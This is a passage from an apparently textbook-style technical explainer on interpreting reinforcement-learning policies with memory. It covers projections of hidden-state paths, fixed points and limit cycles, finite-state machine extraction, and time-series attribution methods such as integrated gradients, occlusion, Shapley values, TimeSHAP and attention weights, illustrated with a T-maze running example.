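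The failure monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* relies on such rows, and its rule for naming them addresses the problem with the green armour. The researchers fix a list of possible names, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", before looking at any values. A feature gets a name only if the name is true almost every time the feature is active, and the feature is active in a large enough share of the moments when the name is true. The name must then pass the same test on new episodes, with no single episode supplying too many of the cases. When the researchers applied the rule to the raw units of the same policy, no names passed.

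They also forced features to stay on while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement in one policy, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Forcing random features by the same amount did not steer the arm.

Researchers still disagree about how many features should be called general. An earlier study of robot policies classed at most one in ten as general, with the rest active only in particular scenes or episodes. The monitor's developers blame the study's method, which averaged all the vectors from a frame into one before looking for features, then had a person name each feature by viewing the episodes in which it was active. But under the developers' own rule, a feature that follows something missing from the list gets no name, and the monitor ignores it.

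## Following memory as a path: projections, cycles and state diagrams

The numbers in a hidden state can serve as coordinates as well as fill the rows of a heat map. At each step, a memory of 128 units is then one point in a 128-dimensional space, and an episode of 525 steps is a path through 525 points. This view suits networks that spread information over many units, because the path reflects all the units together.

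In the T-maze, the left-light and right-light paths separate at step 1 and have to stay apart all the way to the junction, but a two-dimensional drawing can hide this gap. Suppose the state varies in three directions. One tracks progress along the corridor from 1 to 11, one alternates between +1 and −1 at each step, and one holds the light as +0.5 or −0.5. Their variances are about 10, 1 and 0.25. A two-dimensional drawing made with principal component analysis (PCA) would keep the first two directions, which account for 98 per cent of the variance. It would drop the direction that holds the light, so the two paths would lie exactly on top of each other.

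### What distances mean in three kinds of projection

PCA is a linear projection of the data. Two other common methods use nonlinear projections to keep similar points together. *t-SNE* converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the dots on the plot to match those probabilities as well as it can. *UMAP* links each point to its nearest neighbours and lays out the resulting network.

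| What the drawing shows | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Two dots far apart | The states differ at least that much | The states are probably not close neighbours, but the distance has no fixed scale |
| Two dots close together | The states may still differ in a hidden direction | The states are usually similar |
| Two parallel arrows of equal length | The same change in the plotted components | Possibly two unrelated changes |
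| Separate clusters | A real gap in the plotted components | A real gap, or one that the method created |
| A sudden jump in a path | A large change of state | A large change, or a place where the method tore a continuous path |

The t-SNE view that the DRLViz experts liked best can therefore show which moments had similar memories, but not how different two clusters were.

Another common cause of clusters in sequence data is that memory usually changes little from one step to the next. A point's nearest neighbours are therefore often the steps just before and after it, and a cluster may be only a stretch of one episode. Colouring the points by episode reveals this, since a cluster that represents a recurring situation should contain points from many episodes.

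### Projecting whole episodes with VISITOR

*VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) plots the observations from several agents' episodes in one shared UMAP projection, so that a position means the same thing for every agent, and joins consecutive observations with lines. Metz and colleagues preferred UMAP to PCA and t-SNE for its balance between local detail and overall layout.

Three more views are useful for particular questions. The first merges nearly identical situations into a single dot and bundles the lines between dots, so agents that behave alike share a thick line and it is easy to see where their behaviour diverges. The second shows a projection of the network's activations beside the projection of the observations. If two situations are far apart in the observation projection but close together in the activation projection, the network may not be distinguishing them.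 The third plots changes, with each dot showing the difference between two consecutive states, combined with the action.

Projecting activations matters most for an agent with memory. In the T-maze, every corridor image is the same, so a projection of observations would plot both kinds of episode at the same point between steps 2 and 10.

Eight experts tried the tool on Atari games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, two of the five experts who did the task used the projection to discover that the agent had learned to surface for oxygen. The vertical position of the dots roughly followed the submarine's depth, and the horizontal position followed the agent's estimate of future reward. The experts had to work out what the axes meant by comparing dots with images, because UMAP does not assign meanings to its axes. Only two of the five noticed that the agent also had to collect divers before refilling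 its oxygen.

The experts made most of their progress with the reward chart and the game images. The six experts in the first round made little use of the projection, which they found hard to interpret and sometimes overwhelming. Metz and colleagues then added views, including the one with merged situations, which the four participants in the second round rated 5.5 out of 7. No group worked without the projection, so the study can't show how much it adds to a reward chart and a video.

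### Smooth curves from random steps

A smooth curve in a PCA drawing looks like the trace of an orderly process, but random movement produces one too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, took 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions and projected the walk. They were interested in how a network's weights move during training, but the mathematics applies to any such path. In a walk of $n$ steps, the position along component $k$ at step $t$ is close to

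$$c_k \cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

where $c_k$ is a constant. Plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola, because $\cos 2x = 2\cos^2 x - 1$. Plotting the second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself once and encloses a loop, which a reader could mistake for a memory returning to an earlier state. A high share of explained variance is no safeguard, since the first two components of a long random walk hold about 61 and 15 per cent of its variance.

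An analyst can therefore draw a random walk with the same number and size of steps beside the real path. Plotting several rounds of the same behaviour also helps, because a random walk does not retrace its own loop.

An untrained network is another useful baseline. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up an object. They recorded 64 hidden-layer values at each step of three successful episodes, projected them with PCA and coloured the points by reward. In the trained policies, points with similar rewards lay close together. The same was true of a network with random weights when its input was a compressed code that a separate network had learned from the camera images, but not when its input was the images themselves.

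The order was therefore already in the code. Reward in this task rises as the gripper approaches the object, so the colours largely follow the gripper's position. Any network that responds smoothly to an input containing that position will tend to place similar positions close together, whether or not it has learned to grasp.

### Where memory comes to rest

A path shows where memory went in one episode. To learn where it tends to go, researchers hold the observation constant, write the update as $F(h) = f(h, o)$, and look for *fixed points*, states that the update leaves unchanged. A standard search, which David Sussillo and Omri Barak described in 2013, starts from many recorded states and minimises

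$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert F(h) - h \rvert^2$$

This is half the squared distance that the state moves in one update, so it is zero at a fixed point. A minimum slightly above zero marks a place where the state moves very slowly, which can also serve as memory for a while.

Suppose the T-maze agent stores the light in one number, and that in the corridor the update is $F(h) = \tanh(2h)$.

| $h$ | $F(h)$ | $q(h)$ | Slope of $F$ |
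|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.762 | 0.034 | 0.84 |
| 0.958 | 0.958 | 0 | 0.17 |

The fixed points are 0, 0.958 and, by symmetry, −0.958. The slope at each point determines its *stability*, because each update multiplies a small displacement from the point by that slope. A displacement of 0.01 from 0 grows to 0.02 and then 0.04, so 0 is unstable. The same displacement from 0.958 shrinks to 0.0017 in one step, so 0.958 is stable. If a left light sets the memory to 0.1, the memory moves through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 towards 0.958, where it can stay for a corridor of any length. If a right light sets it to −0.1, it moves towards −0.958.

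With many units, the slope becomes a matrix of slopes, the *Jacobian*. A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of this matrix has a magnitude below 1. These results hold only for the chosen observation. When the image changes, $F$ changes too, and the fixed points may move or vanish before the memory reaches them.

Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained networks to judge one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, according to a cue. They found the networks' fixed points, the states where activity comes to rest, by presenting a stimulus for a long time. Two stable fixed points held the final choice. While the signals were on, networks trained by reinforcement learning often settled into a *quasi-periodic* oscillation (one that never repeats exactly), especially if the signals were weak. Networks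 trained on the correct answers nearly always came to rest at fixed points. Starting the reinforcement learning networks from a wider range of random weights produced more oscillations. An oscillation in a projection may therefore reflect how the network was trained as much as what the task requires.

### Closed loops in repeated episodes

Memory can also settle into a *limit cycle*, a closed loop that nearby paths approach, so a disturbed state returns to it. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li and colleagues searched for such loops in two families of tasks. One was random mazes on a 10 by 10 grid, where the agent sees only the 3 by 3 area around it. The other was Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generate new levels, including CoinRun, Heist and Jumper.

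The policies were simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba models. Some learned through PPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, and others through evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. Each agent attempted the same maze or level several times in a row. It returned to the start each time but kept its hidden state, so it could explore at first and use what it had found later.

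Once an agent's behaviour had settled, PCA plots of its hidden state showed a closed loop for all three kinds of network and both training methods. A path that looks closed in a plot could still be open in another dimension, so Li and colleagues measured the gap between its start and end in the full hidden space, which was about $10^{-5}$. They had already discarded paths that failed to close within a set limit, so this measurement confirms that real loops exist but doesn't show how common they are.

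The researchers then added random noise to the hidden state at a single step. In most tasks, the path left the loop but soon returned. In Bossfight and Bigfish, it could wander for much longer. These games contain enemies or fish that keep moving, so the agent has to react to new situations and its observations repeat less.

To put a number on recovery, they ran pairs of episodes that differed only by a tiny disturbance and tracked the separation $\delta$ between them. The *finite-time Lyapunov indicator* is the average logarithm of the change in separation over $K$ steps:

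$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\ln\frac{\delta_{t+k+1}}{\delta_{t+k}}$$

A negative value means that the two runs converge, and a positive value means that they drift apart. Suppose the separations are 0.010, 0.008 and 0.0064. Each is 0.8 times the previous one, and $\ln 0.8$ is about −0.22, so the indicator is −0.22 per step. (The formula in the paper divides the $K$ terms by $K-1$. That would double the answer here, but it makes a difference of only 0.1 per cent over the 1,000 steps that the researchers used.)

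The intermediate separations cancel in this sum, leaving $\lambda = \ln(\delta_{t+K}/\delta_t)/K$. Separations of 0.010, 0.050 and 0.0064 therefore also give −0.22, even though the runs were five times further apart halfway through than at the start. To find long detours like those in Bossfight, an analyst needs to plot the separation itself over time.

The indicator was consistently negative for the trained policies in the three settings that Li and colleagues plotted (a GRU in mazes, and a GRU and a Mamba model in Jumper). It was positive for networks with random weights. However, the indicator would also be negative if memory rested at a stable fixed point, so a negative value supports a limit cycle only when the path also forms a closed loop. Some random networks are also stable, because every update brings different states closer together in a simple network whose recurrent weights are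 small enough.

The researchers also computed the eigenvalues of a continuous-time approximation to the network at 50 points around one maze loop, and all had negative real parts. This test suits a system that changes continuously, but the network updates in steps. An update that multiplies a displacement by −1.5 would pass, because the approximation subtracts 1 and gets −2.5, yet the displacement would grow at every step. The paired runs are better evidence because they use the network's real updates.

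### How resets drive the loops

These loops appeared in settled episodes that repeat because each reset returns the agent to the same place, where it receives the same images and takes the same route. A repeating input can produce a loop even in a network that has learned nothing. For example, a memory with the update $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + u_t$ and an input $u$ that alternates between 1 and 0 settles into alternating between 1.33 and 0.67 from any starting value. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if every update shrinks differences between states by at least some fixed proportion, and the input repeats every $T$ steps, the memory converges on a single cycle that also repeats every $T$ steps.

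Li and colleagues argue that the resets are only part of the explanation. They repeatedly fed the observations from one real loop to a trained network, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. Many of these states settled into stable cycles that produced the wrong actions, which in a live episode would have changed the observations and broken the cycle. Only a few tight clusters produced the right action at every step. Repeating the input was therefore enough to create a loop, but the loop could persist in the task only if it also produced the correct actions. They expect that tasks without repeated episodes may produce fixed points or chaotic paths instead.

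### Comparing loops with routes

The same study compared the loops with the agents' behaviour. It turned each route into a grid of values that fade with distance from the route, and reduced each loop to the average of its hidden states. Canonical correlation analysis then found the combinations of hidden values and grid values that rise and fall together most closely. The correlations stayed above 0.7 for ten successive combinations. In a control with random hidden states, chosen only to produce the same actions, they fell sharply after three.

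The distances between loop centres also tracked the distances between routes. The correlation was 0.95 for a Mamba policy in mazes, 0.85 for a Mamba policy in Jumper and 0.75 for a GRU in Jumper. (The researchers also altered parts of the hidden state to test their effect on behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.)

This match concerns where the loops lie, not their shapes, although Li and colleagues describe it as a match between the geometry of loops and the geometry of behaviour. Two loops with very different outlines can have the same centre. The grid also loses the direction of travel, so a route and its reverse look identical. A stricter control would be an untrained recurrent network that receives the same observations, since its average state would also depend on the route.

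### Walking phases

Recording the state once per cycle turns the cycle into a fixed point, which is easier to test for stability. *HALO* (2026) applies this idea to legged robots by learning a compressed state and a map from one footstep to the next. According to its abstract, it is unclear when stability in the compressed space carries over to the full robot. This problem affects every method in this section.

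Walking repeats the same movements without any resets. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matuki and Sato, 2026) looks for recurring phases in three simulated robots: the four-legged Ant, the HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2D. Their policies have no recurrent memory and choose each action from the current state, so the repetition comes from the body and the policy acting on each other, and the paths run through body states and actions.

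The method describes each step by its state, its action, and the state and action that follow. This separates two similar postures that lead to different movements. UMAP reduces the descriptions to two dimensions, and a clustering algorithm groups them into phases. An earlier study, *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026), grouped the HalfCheetah's steps by state alone. It then fitted a simple model to each phase to show how much each feature, such as a joint angle or a speed, contributes to the action.

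To choose the number of phases, Yasui and colleagues use a score that rewards leaving a phase often and for the same destination, with a penalty for adding phases:

$$C = \sum_i w_i\,(1 - P_{ii})\,\max_{j \ne i} P_{ij}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of steps in phase $i$, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the next step belongs to phase $j$. The score was 0.846 for the HalfCheetah, 0.462 for the Ant and 0.023 for the Walker2D.

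The Walker2D's gait may be regular despite its low score, because both factors in the score shrink when a phase lasts for several steps. A perfectly regular cycle scores 1 if every phase lasts one step, but only about 0.023 if the robot has an 85 per cent chance of staying in its phase at each step. The Walker2D stayed in its phases the longest. The HalfCheetah's phases lasted about one step each, so its seven or eight phases may be little more than successive frames of a stride.

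In the drawings, the paths tended to circle the centre in one direction, a tendency scored from 0 to 1. Compared with the earlier method, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.67 for the Ant and from 0.61 to 0.76 for the HalfCheetah. For the Walker2D it rose only from 0.40 to 0.48, well within the variation between runs.

### Reducing a policy to a state diagram

Phases joined by arrows describe behaviour but cannot reproduce it. A *Moore machine* can stand in for the policy. It has a finite list of states, each with one action, and a table that gives the next state for every observation. This one solves the T-maze:

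| Current state | Left light | Right light | Corridor | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | L | R | – | – |
| L (go forward) | – | – | L | Turn left |
| R (go forward) | – | – | R | Turn right |

States L and R have the same action, but the machine has to keep them separate because the same junction image must lead to different turns. The diagram shows that the memory holds only which light came on, not the distance travelled.

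Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract such machines from trained networks. They first record the hidden states and the features that the policy computes from each image. They then train a small network to compress each hidden state into a list of values, each −1, 0 or 1, and to rebuild the state from that list. A second small network does the same for the image features.

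They then insert both networks into the policy, so that its memory and input must pass through these lists. If the score falls, they train the altered policy to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they run the policy, treat each distinct list as a state or an observation, record the transitions, and merge states that the record does not distinguish. On artificial tasks where the correct machine was known, this method recovered it in 11 of 12 configurations.

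The machine for a Pong policy shrank from 373 states and 372 observations to 3 states and 10 observations, and still got the maximum score of 21. Each observation led to the same state whatever had come before, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needed no memory. The Bowling machine had only one observation, so the policy played a fixed series of actions and ignored the screen.

The compression can lose rare but important moments. In Breakout, the original policy scored 773 and the machines between 377 and 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine did not press it. The diagram also omits how close each decision was, since every state has a single action. It reduces continuous quantities such as speed to a limited number of levels.

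### Finding the choices that matter

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the smallest machines hard to interpret. In a Pong machine, a single state covered screens that had no obvious connection. This is partly because the transition table is mostly empty. The earlier Pong machine has 373 states and 372 observations, which make 138,756 possible pairs, and a game that unfolds the same way every time visits very few of them. The merging algorithm can fill in the empty entries in any way that lets it merge more states.

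Danesh and colleagues therefore keep the large machine and simplify the drawing. A chain of states with no alternatives becomes one dotted arrow labelled with its length, and parallel arrows between two states become one. The states that remain are *decision points*, where the next state depends on the observation. A Pong machine with 384 states had only one decision point. The policy reached it once in each round and then entered one of three loops. The screens that led to different loops were almost identical, but the ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the policy responded to this difference.

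To find out whether the choice mattered, the researchers removed branches one at a time and kept each removal that didn't lower the score. The Pong policy still scored 21 with a single loop. In all seven Atari games they tested, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score.

One study describes a Pong policy that responds to the screen without memory, and the other describes a policy that can play a fixed sequence without the screen. These descriptions are compatible because these versions of the games contain no randomness. The same actions always produce the same screens, so the screen and the position in the sequence carry the same information. A record of normal play therefore can't show which of them the policy relies on. The pruned policy would have no way to adjust if the ball started somewhere new.

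In tasks with random starting conditions, some decision points remained. CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, had two. At the first, the policy pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. The second controls the switch back and also depends on the pole's angle. Lunar Lander kept 230 of its 249 decision points, too many for a reader to summarise. In Atari games with added randomness, episodes shared few states, so the method did not produce a diagram that was easy to analyse. The researchers could not tell whether this was because of how they compressed the memory or because the policies had stored many separate routines.

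## Tracing an action back to earlier observations

A state diagram shows how a policy's memory can change, but not which past reading led to a particular action. To find that reading, an analyst can draw a grid with a column for each past step and a row for each sensor *channel*, such as one joint angle. The colour of each cell shows the reading's *attribution*, a score for how strongly that reading influenced the action.

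Suppose the T-maze agent has four channels: the light and the distances to the walls on its left, on its right and ahead. By the junction at step 11, its grid has 44 cells. A cell's colour usually shows its influence on the difference between two actions' scores, so the colours depend on which two actions the analyst compares. Comparing left with right should pick out the light at step 1, while comparing left with forward should pick out the wall distances at step 11, which reveal the junction.

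An agent acts at every step, so explaining a whole episode requires one grid per action, covering only the steps up to that action. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) does this for a network that makes a new prediction at each step of a patient's stay in intensive care. A 525-step Doom episode would need 525 grids, so in practice the analyst has to choose a few actions to explain.

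### What a gradient can miss

The cheapest attribution is the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when one reading changes slightly:

$$g_{i,t} = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{i,t}}\right|$$

Here $y$ is the difference between the two actions' scores, and $x_{i,t}$ is the reading of channel $i$ at step $t$. One forward and one backward pass through the policy fill the whole grid. As with warping distances, the analyst has to rescale the channels first, because the gradient for a distance is 1,000 times larger when it is measured in metres than in millimetres.

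A more serious problem is that a reading can determine an action even when a slight change to it would make no difference. The corridor memory from the previous section updates by $\tanh(2h)$. A left light sets it to 0.1, and it then climbs towards 0.958. Multiplying the slopes of the nine updates between steps 1 and 10 gives a gradient of about 0.0004, so a slightly brighter light would leave the memory at step 10 almost unchanged. But a right light would have sent the memory to −0.958 and reversed the turn. The light's cell is therefore nearly blank even though the light determined the turn. In general, the gradient reveals less about what put a memory at a stable point when the memory settles there more firmly.

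*Integrated gradients* reduces this problem by starting from a reference input $b$, such as an episode with no light, and averaging the gradient along a straight line from $b$ to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_{i,t} = (x_{i,t} - b_{i,t}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the two inputs. In the corridor, the light's score would account for the memory's change from 0 to 0.958. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at points along the line, often about 20 of them.

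### Choosing a value for a missing sensor

*Occlusion* replaces one reading at a time, reruns the policy and records how much the output changes. For 44 cells this takes 45 runs, including one with nothing replaced. Occlusion detects the stored light that the gradient missed, if the replacement is suitable.

To remove an observation, the analyst has to replace it with some number, because the network still needs an input. If the log uses −1 for a left light, 1 for a right light and 0 for no light, then 0 works well. If it uses 0 for left, 1 for right and 2 for off, replacing a left light with 0 changes nothing, and its cell stays blank. For a joint angle, 0 may be a real and unusual pose. The average over the training data can be just as unusual, because an arm that works at −60 and +60 degrees has an average angle of 0, which it may never reach.

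*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a bank's fraud detector by replacing inputs with their training averages. The researchers found that two input features scored zero in every case because they never varied, which made the replacement identical to the original. A blank cell can therefore mean that the network ignores a reading, or only that the replacement was too similar to it.

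Occlusion also fails when two readings carry the same information. Suppose the light stays on for steps 1 and 2, and seeing it at either step is enough to put left ahead of right by 1 point. Blanking either one alone leaves the lead at 1, so both steps score zero. This problem is common with agents because consecutive camera frames are usually almost the same.

### Sharing credit with Shapley values

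*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, share the credit between such readings. The calculation starts with every reading blanked and restores them one at a time in some order, recording how much each one changes the output. A reading's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the example with two flashes, whichever flash is restored first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets 0.5.

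In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in networks that forecast time series. They gave a network two noisy copies of one signal and measured the loss from removing both. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, removing them one at a time credited the pair with 50 per cent of that loss, and Shapley values credited it with 104 per cent. At a correlation of 0.20, the two methods gave indistinguishable results.

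Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation. It requires a run for every combination of blanked and restored readings, so each extra reading doubles the number of runs. Zhao and colleagues instead sample random orders of the readings and pair each order with its reverse, which can reduce the sampling error. The table shows how much computation each method would need for one turn in the T-maze.

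| Method | Runs of the policy |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forwards, 1 backwards |
| Integrated gradients with 20 points | 20 forwards, 20 backwards |
| Occlusion of each cell | 45 |
| Exact Shapley values for the 11 steps | 2,048 |
| Sampled Shapley values for the 44 cells (32 orders and their reverses) | 2,880 |
| Exact Shapley values for the 44 cells | About 17.6 trillion |

Shapley values still depend on what replaces the removed readings. Zhao and colleagues tested rankings by deleting the highest-ranked readings first and measuring how fast the forecasts got worse. When they replaced deleted readings with averages, the Shapley ranking beat the one from one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 runs. The advantage disappeared when they used values estimated from the remaining readings instead. Their scores also measure how much each reading reduced the forecasting error, which requires knowing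 the right answer. An agent's log rarely contains the right action, so an analyst would have to score the change in the output instead.

### TimeSHAP and the cost of a long history

KernelSHAP, a standard method for estimating Shapley values, normally explains a network with a single input. Bento and colleagues considered three ways to apply it to a recurrent network. Holding the hidden state fixed would give all the credit to the latest input. Treating the hidden state as one more input would produce a single score for the entire past. They chose the third, blanking readings anywhere in the sequence and rerunning the network from the start. Depending on what they blank, this scores each step, each channel or each single reading.

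The fraud detector was a GRU that processed logins, transactions and changes to account settings. On average, the latest event accounted for 41 per cent of the fraud score and earlier events for the rest. One account with 286 events got a fraud score of 0.84. The latest transaction contributed only 0.001, while a change to the account's settings four events earlier contributed 0.48, which a method that examined only the current input would have missed.

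The median sequence length was 138.5 events, far too many for an exact calculation, so TimeSHAP merges old events into one block. It starts at the end of the sequence and moves a dividing line backwards, comparing everything before the line with everything after it, until the older part contributes less than a set threshold. A threshold of 0.025 cut the median length to 14 events and raised the share of sequences short enough for exact values from 10 to 58 per cent.

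When scoring individual cells, TimeSHAP assumes that the important ones lie where important steps and channels intersect. For example, suppose two of 60 steps and three of 10 channels stand out. TimeSHAP scores the six cells where they intersect separately and merges everything else into seven groups, which leaves $2^{13}$ (8,192) combinations instead of $2^{600}$.

The scores are still noisy. Over ten repeats, the standard deviation of the step scores was 1.71 times their mean without merging and 0.98 times with it. Scores close to zero inflate this ratio, but an analyst should repeat the calculation and keep only the cells that stay bright.

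Merging works for fraud detection because old events rarely matter. In the T-maze, the light appears in the oldest step, so the older part always contributes a lot and the method never merges anything. It would save no work even with a corridor of 1,500 steps. Merging can also hide events that cancel out. If one old event adds 0.3 to the output and another subtracts 0.3, the block that contains them looks unimportant.

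### The right moment but the wrong sensor

A grid can highlight the right step but the wrong channel. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 artificial datasets to test for this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each example had 50 channels and 50 steps of random variation. In most of the datasets, they added a constant to chosen cells for one class and subtracted it for the other, so they knew which cells distinguished the classes. They trained LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers to tell the classes apart, then compared the attributions with the altered cells.

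Most methods found the informative time steps but highlighted nearly every channel at those steps. For the LSTMs, blanking the highest-scoring cells reduced accuracy about as fast as blanking random ones. The maps were much better when an image network received the same data as a picture, or when the data had only one channel. Ismail and colleagues concluded that the methods do not properly separate time from channel, but did not identify the exact mathematical cause.

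For gradients in a recurrent network, the chain rule gives part of the explanation:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{i,t}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_{i,t}}$$

Every channel at step $t$ shares the first factor, which measures how much the output depends on the memory at that step. If this factor is large at step 1 of the T-maze, the wall distances at step 1 can get high scores along with the light, because they also affect the hidden state slightly.

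Ismail and colleagues proposed *temporal saliency rescaling*, which scores time steps first and then channels. It blanks all the channels at step $t$, recomputes the attribution map and adds up the changes to get a time score $\Delta_t$. For steps whose score passes a threshold, it blanks one channel at a time and computes a channel score $\Delta_i$ in the same way. The final score for channel $i$ at step $t$ is $\Delta_t \times \Delta_i$.

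This improved most methods moderately. With plain gradients on a convolutional network, a combined score for precision and recall (maximum 1) rose from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. It also takes much more computation, since a 50 by 50 grid needs up to 2,551 maps instead of one, or 301 if only five steps pass the threshold.

An analyst who implements the method should check how it blanks a channel, because the published algorithm blanks it at one step but the formula blanks it at every step. The formula gives each channel a single score for the whole episode. If steps 1 and 11 matter, and the light and the wall distance matter, the grid marks all four combinations of step and channel as important. It would then show the light influencing the turn at step 11, even though the light was off at that step. Blanking the channel at only one step avoids this error.

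Testing an attribution method on a case with a known answer is a good precaution before using it on an agent. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software for this. The software adds a pattern to background noise, records the pattern's position, and measures, for example, what share of the total attribution falls within the pattern. Baer warns that a network may learn some accidental difference between the classes instead of the pattern. An accurate attribution map of that network would then score poorly.

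### When attention weights are misleading

A transformer's attention weights alone don't show how much each earlier step contributed to the output, because the network multiplies each weight by a value vector computed from that step. For example, if one step has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, the weighted sum is 0.5, all of it from the second step.

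*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) tested how misleading the weights can be. The networks it tested used a person's viewing history to predict whether they would watch a short video for at least 18 seconds, or which film they would rate next. These networks recommend items rather than control an agent, but they also have to link an output to earlier steps.

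The researchers trained two copies of each network. The first supplied the attributions. The second learned with 5 per cent of the steps blanked at random, so that blanked inputs would be familiar to it. They then sorted the steps by attribution, blanked them in groups of 5 per cent, and recorded the second network's probability for the target each time. A correlation near −1 between attribution and probability means that blanking the highest-scoring steps lowered the probability most, as it should, while a correlation near +1 means that blanking them lowered it least.

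| Network and method | Videos, 100 steps | Videos, 1,000 steps | Films, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer, attention | +0.93 | +0.18 | −0.95 |
| SASRec, attention | +0.38 | +0.14 | −0.03 |
| BERT4Rec, attention | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.94 |
| Plain transformer, attention × gradient | −0.83 | −0.31 | −0.99 |
| SASRec, attention × gradient | −0.95 | −0.98 | −0.90 |
| BERT4Rec, attention × gradient | −0.88 | −0.92 | −0.96 |
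| Convolutional network, integrated gradients | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.95 |

SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformers designed for recommendation. The same method on the same kind of transformer was almost perfectly wrong on videos but almost perfectly right on films. So even if attention was faithful in one agent, an analyst can't assume it will be faithful in a similar one. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients helped in every case, although the plain transformer still did poorly with 1,000 steps. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to attention spreading more evenly over long sequences.

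A score of +0.93 does not necessarily mean that the steps with high attention weights had no effect on the transformer's prediction. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for an outcome from evidence against it. If the highest weights were on videos that made a long view less likely, blanking those videos would raise the predicted probability and produce a positive correlation. The benchmark also tested integrated gradients only on the convolutional network, so it does not compare gradients with attention in the same model.

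### When one reading predicts the next

A robot's joint angle at one step largely determines its angle at the next. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that this kind of dependence makes most attribution scores unreliable as a summary of what a forecasting network has learned. The paper calls these scores *flat* because each is computed without accounting for other readings through which an influence may pass.

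Suppose the second reading is half the first plus noise. Network A outputs the second reading and ignores the first. Network B outputs the second reading minus the first. If the first reading is 2 above its average, A's expected output is 1 above its average and B's is 1 below. A method that scores the first reading by the size of this shift gives it the same score in both networks, although only B uses it directly.

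This proof is valid against methods that work this way, but the paper extends the argument to Shapley methods in general, which its own experiment contradicts. KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP both gave the first reading a score of 0.00 in a network that ignored it, and positive scores (0.42 and 0.22) in one that used it. Both methods replace the first reading without changing the next one, so replacing a reading that the network ignores has no effect.

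Every Shapley and gradient method failed the second test. In this test, the second reading is an exact multiple of the first. One network uses only the second reading, and another adds a term that compares the two readings and equals zero whenever they keep their usual ratio. The networks behave identically on all real data, but the methods assigned influence to the first reading in the network with the extra term. The paper counts this as an error. For a robot, the result may be a useful warning. If two encoders always agree until one breaks, the two networks will react differently to the fault. Whether it is an error depends on whether the analyst wants to explain recorded behaviour or predict behaviour in new conditions.

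Some methods fill gaps with plausible values based on the other readings. Two of them, FIT and WinIT, avoided both false alarms but also scored the first reading 0.00 when it did have a direct influence. The paper proposes replacing flat scores with a table of each variable's influence on every other variable at each delay, but does not establish how to compute a table that meets the paper's conditions.

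### Influences that pass through the world

An earlier observation can also affect a later action by changing what the agent does in between. If the T-maze agent remembers a left light by staying close to the left wall, attribution methods will miss this effect. They change the light in the log but keep the recorded wall distances, so the grid would highlight the distance at step 11 and leave the light blank.

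Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) include these indirect effects in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a diagram of what affects what, learn each link from recorded episodes, and let a change to one reading spread along the links. In one test, a car has to stop at the end of a road. Its observations include its distance from the start and its distance to the end, which always add up to the length of the road. Its policy uses only the distance to the end, so a saliency map gives the distance from the start a score of zero. The causal method gives both distances the same score, which peaks at 0.502 around when the car begins to brake.

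The zero is correct for the network, and the 0.502 describes what would happen if the car were really somewhere else on the road. The causal method also avoids impossible inputs, such as a car that is close to both ends of a long road. But someone has to supply the diagram or infer it from data, and Wang and colleagues expect difficulty when observations are images.

### Temporal Range, an average of how far back an agent looks

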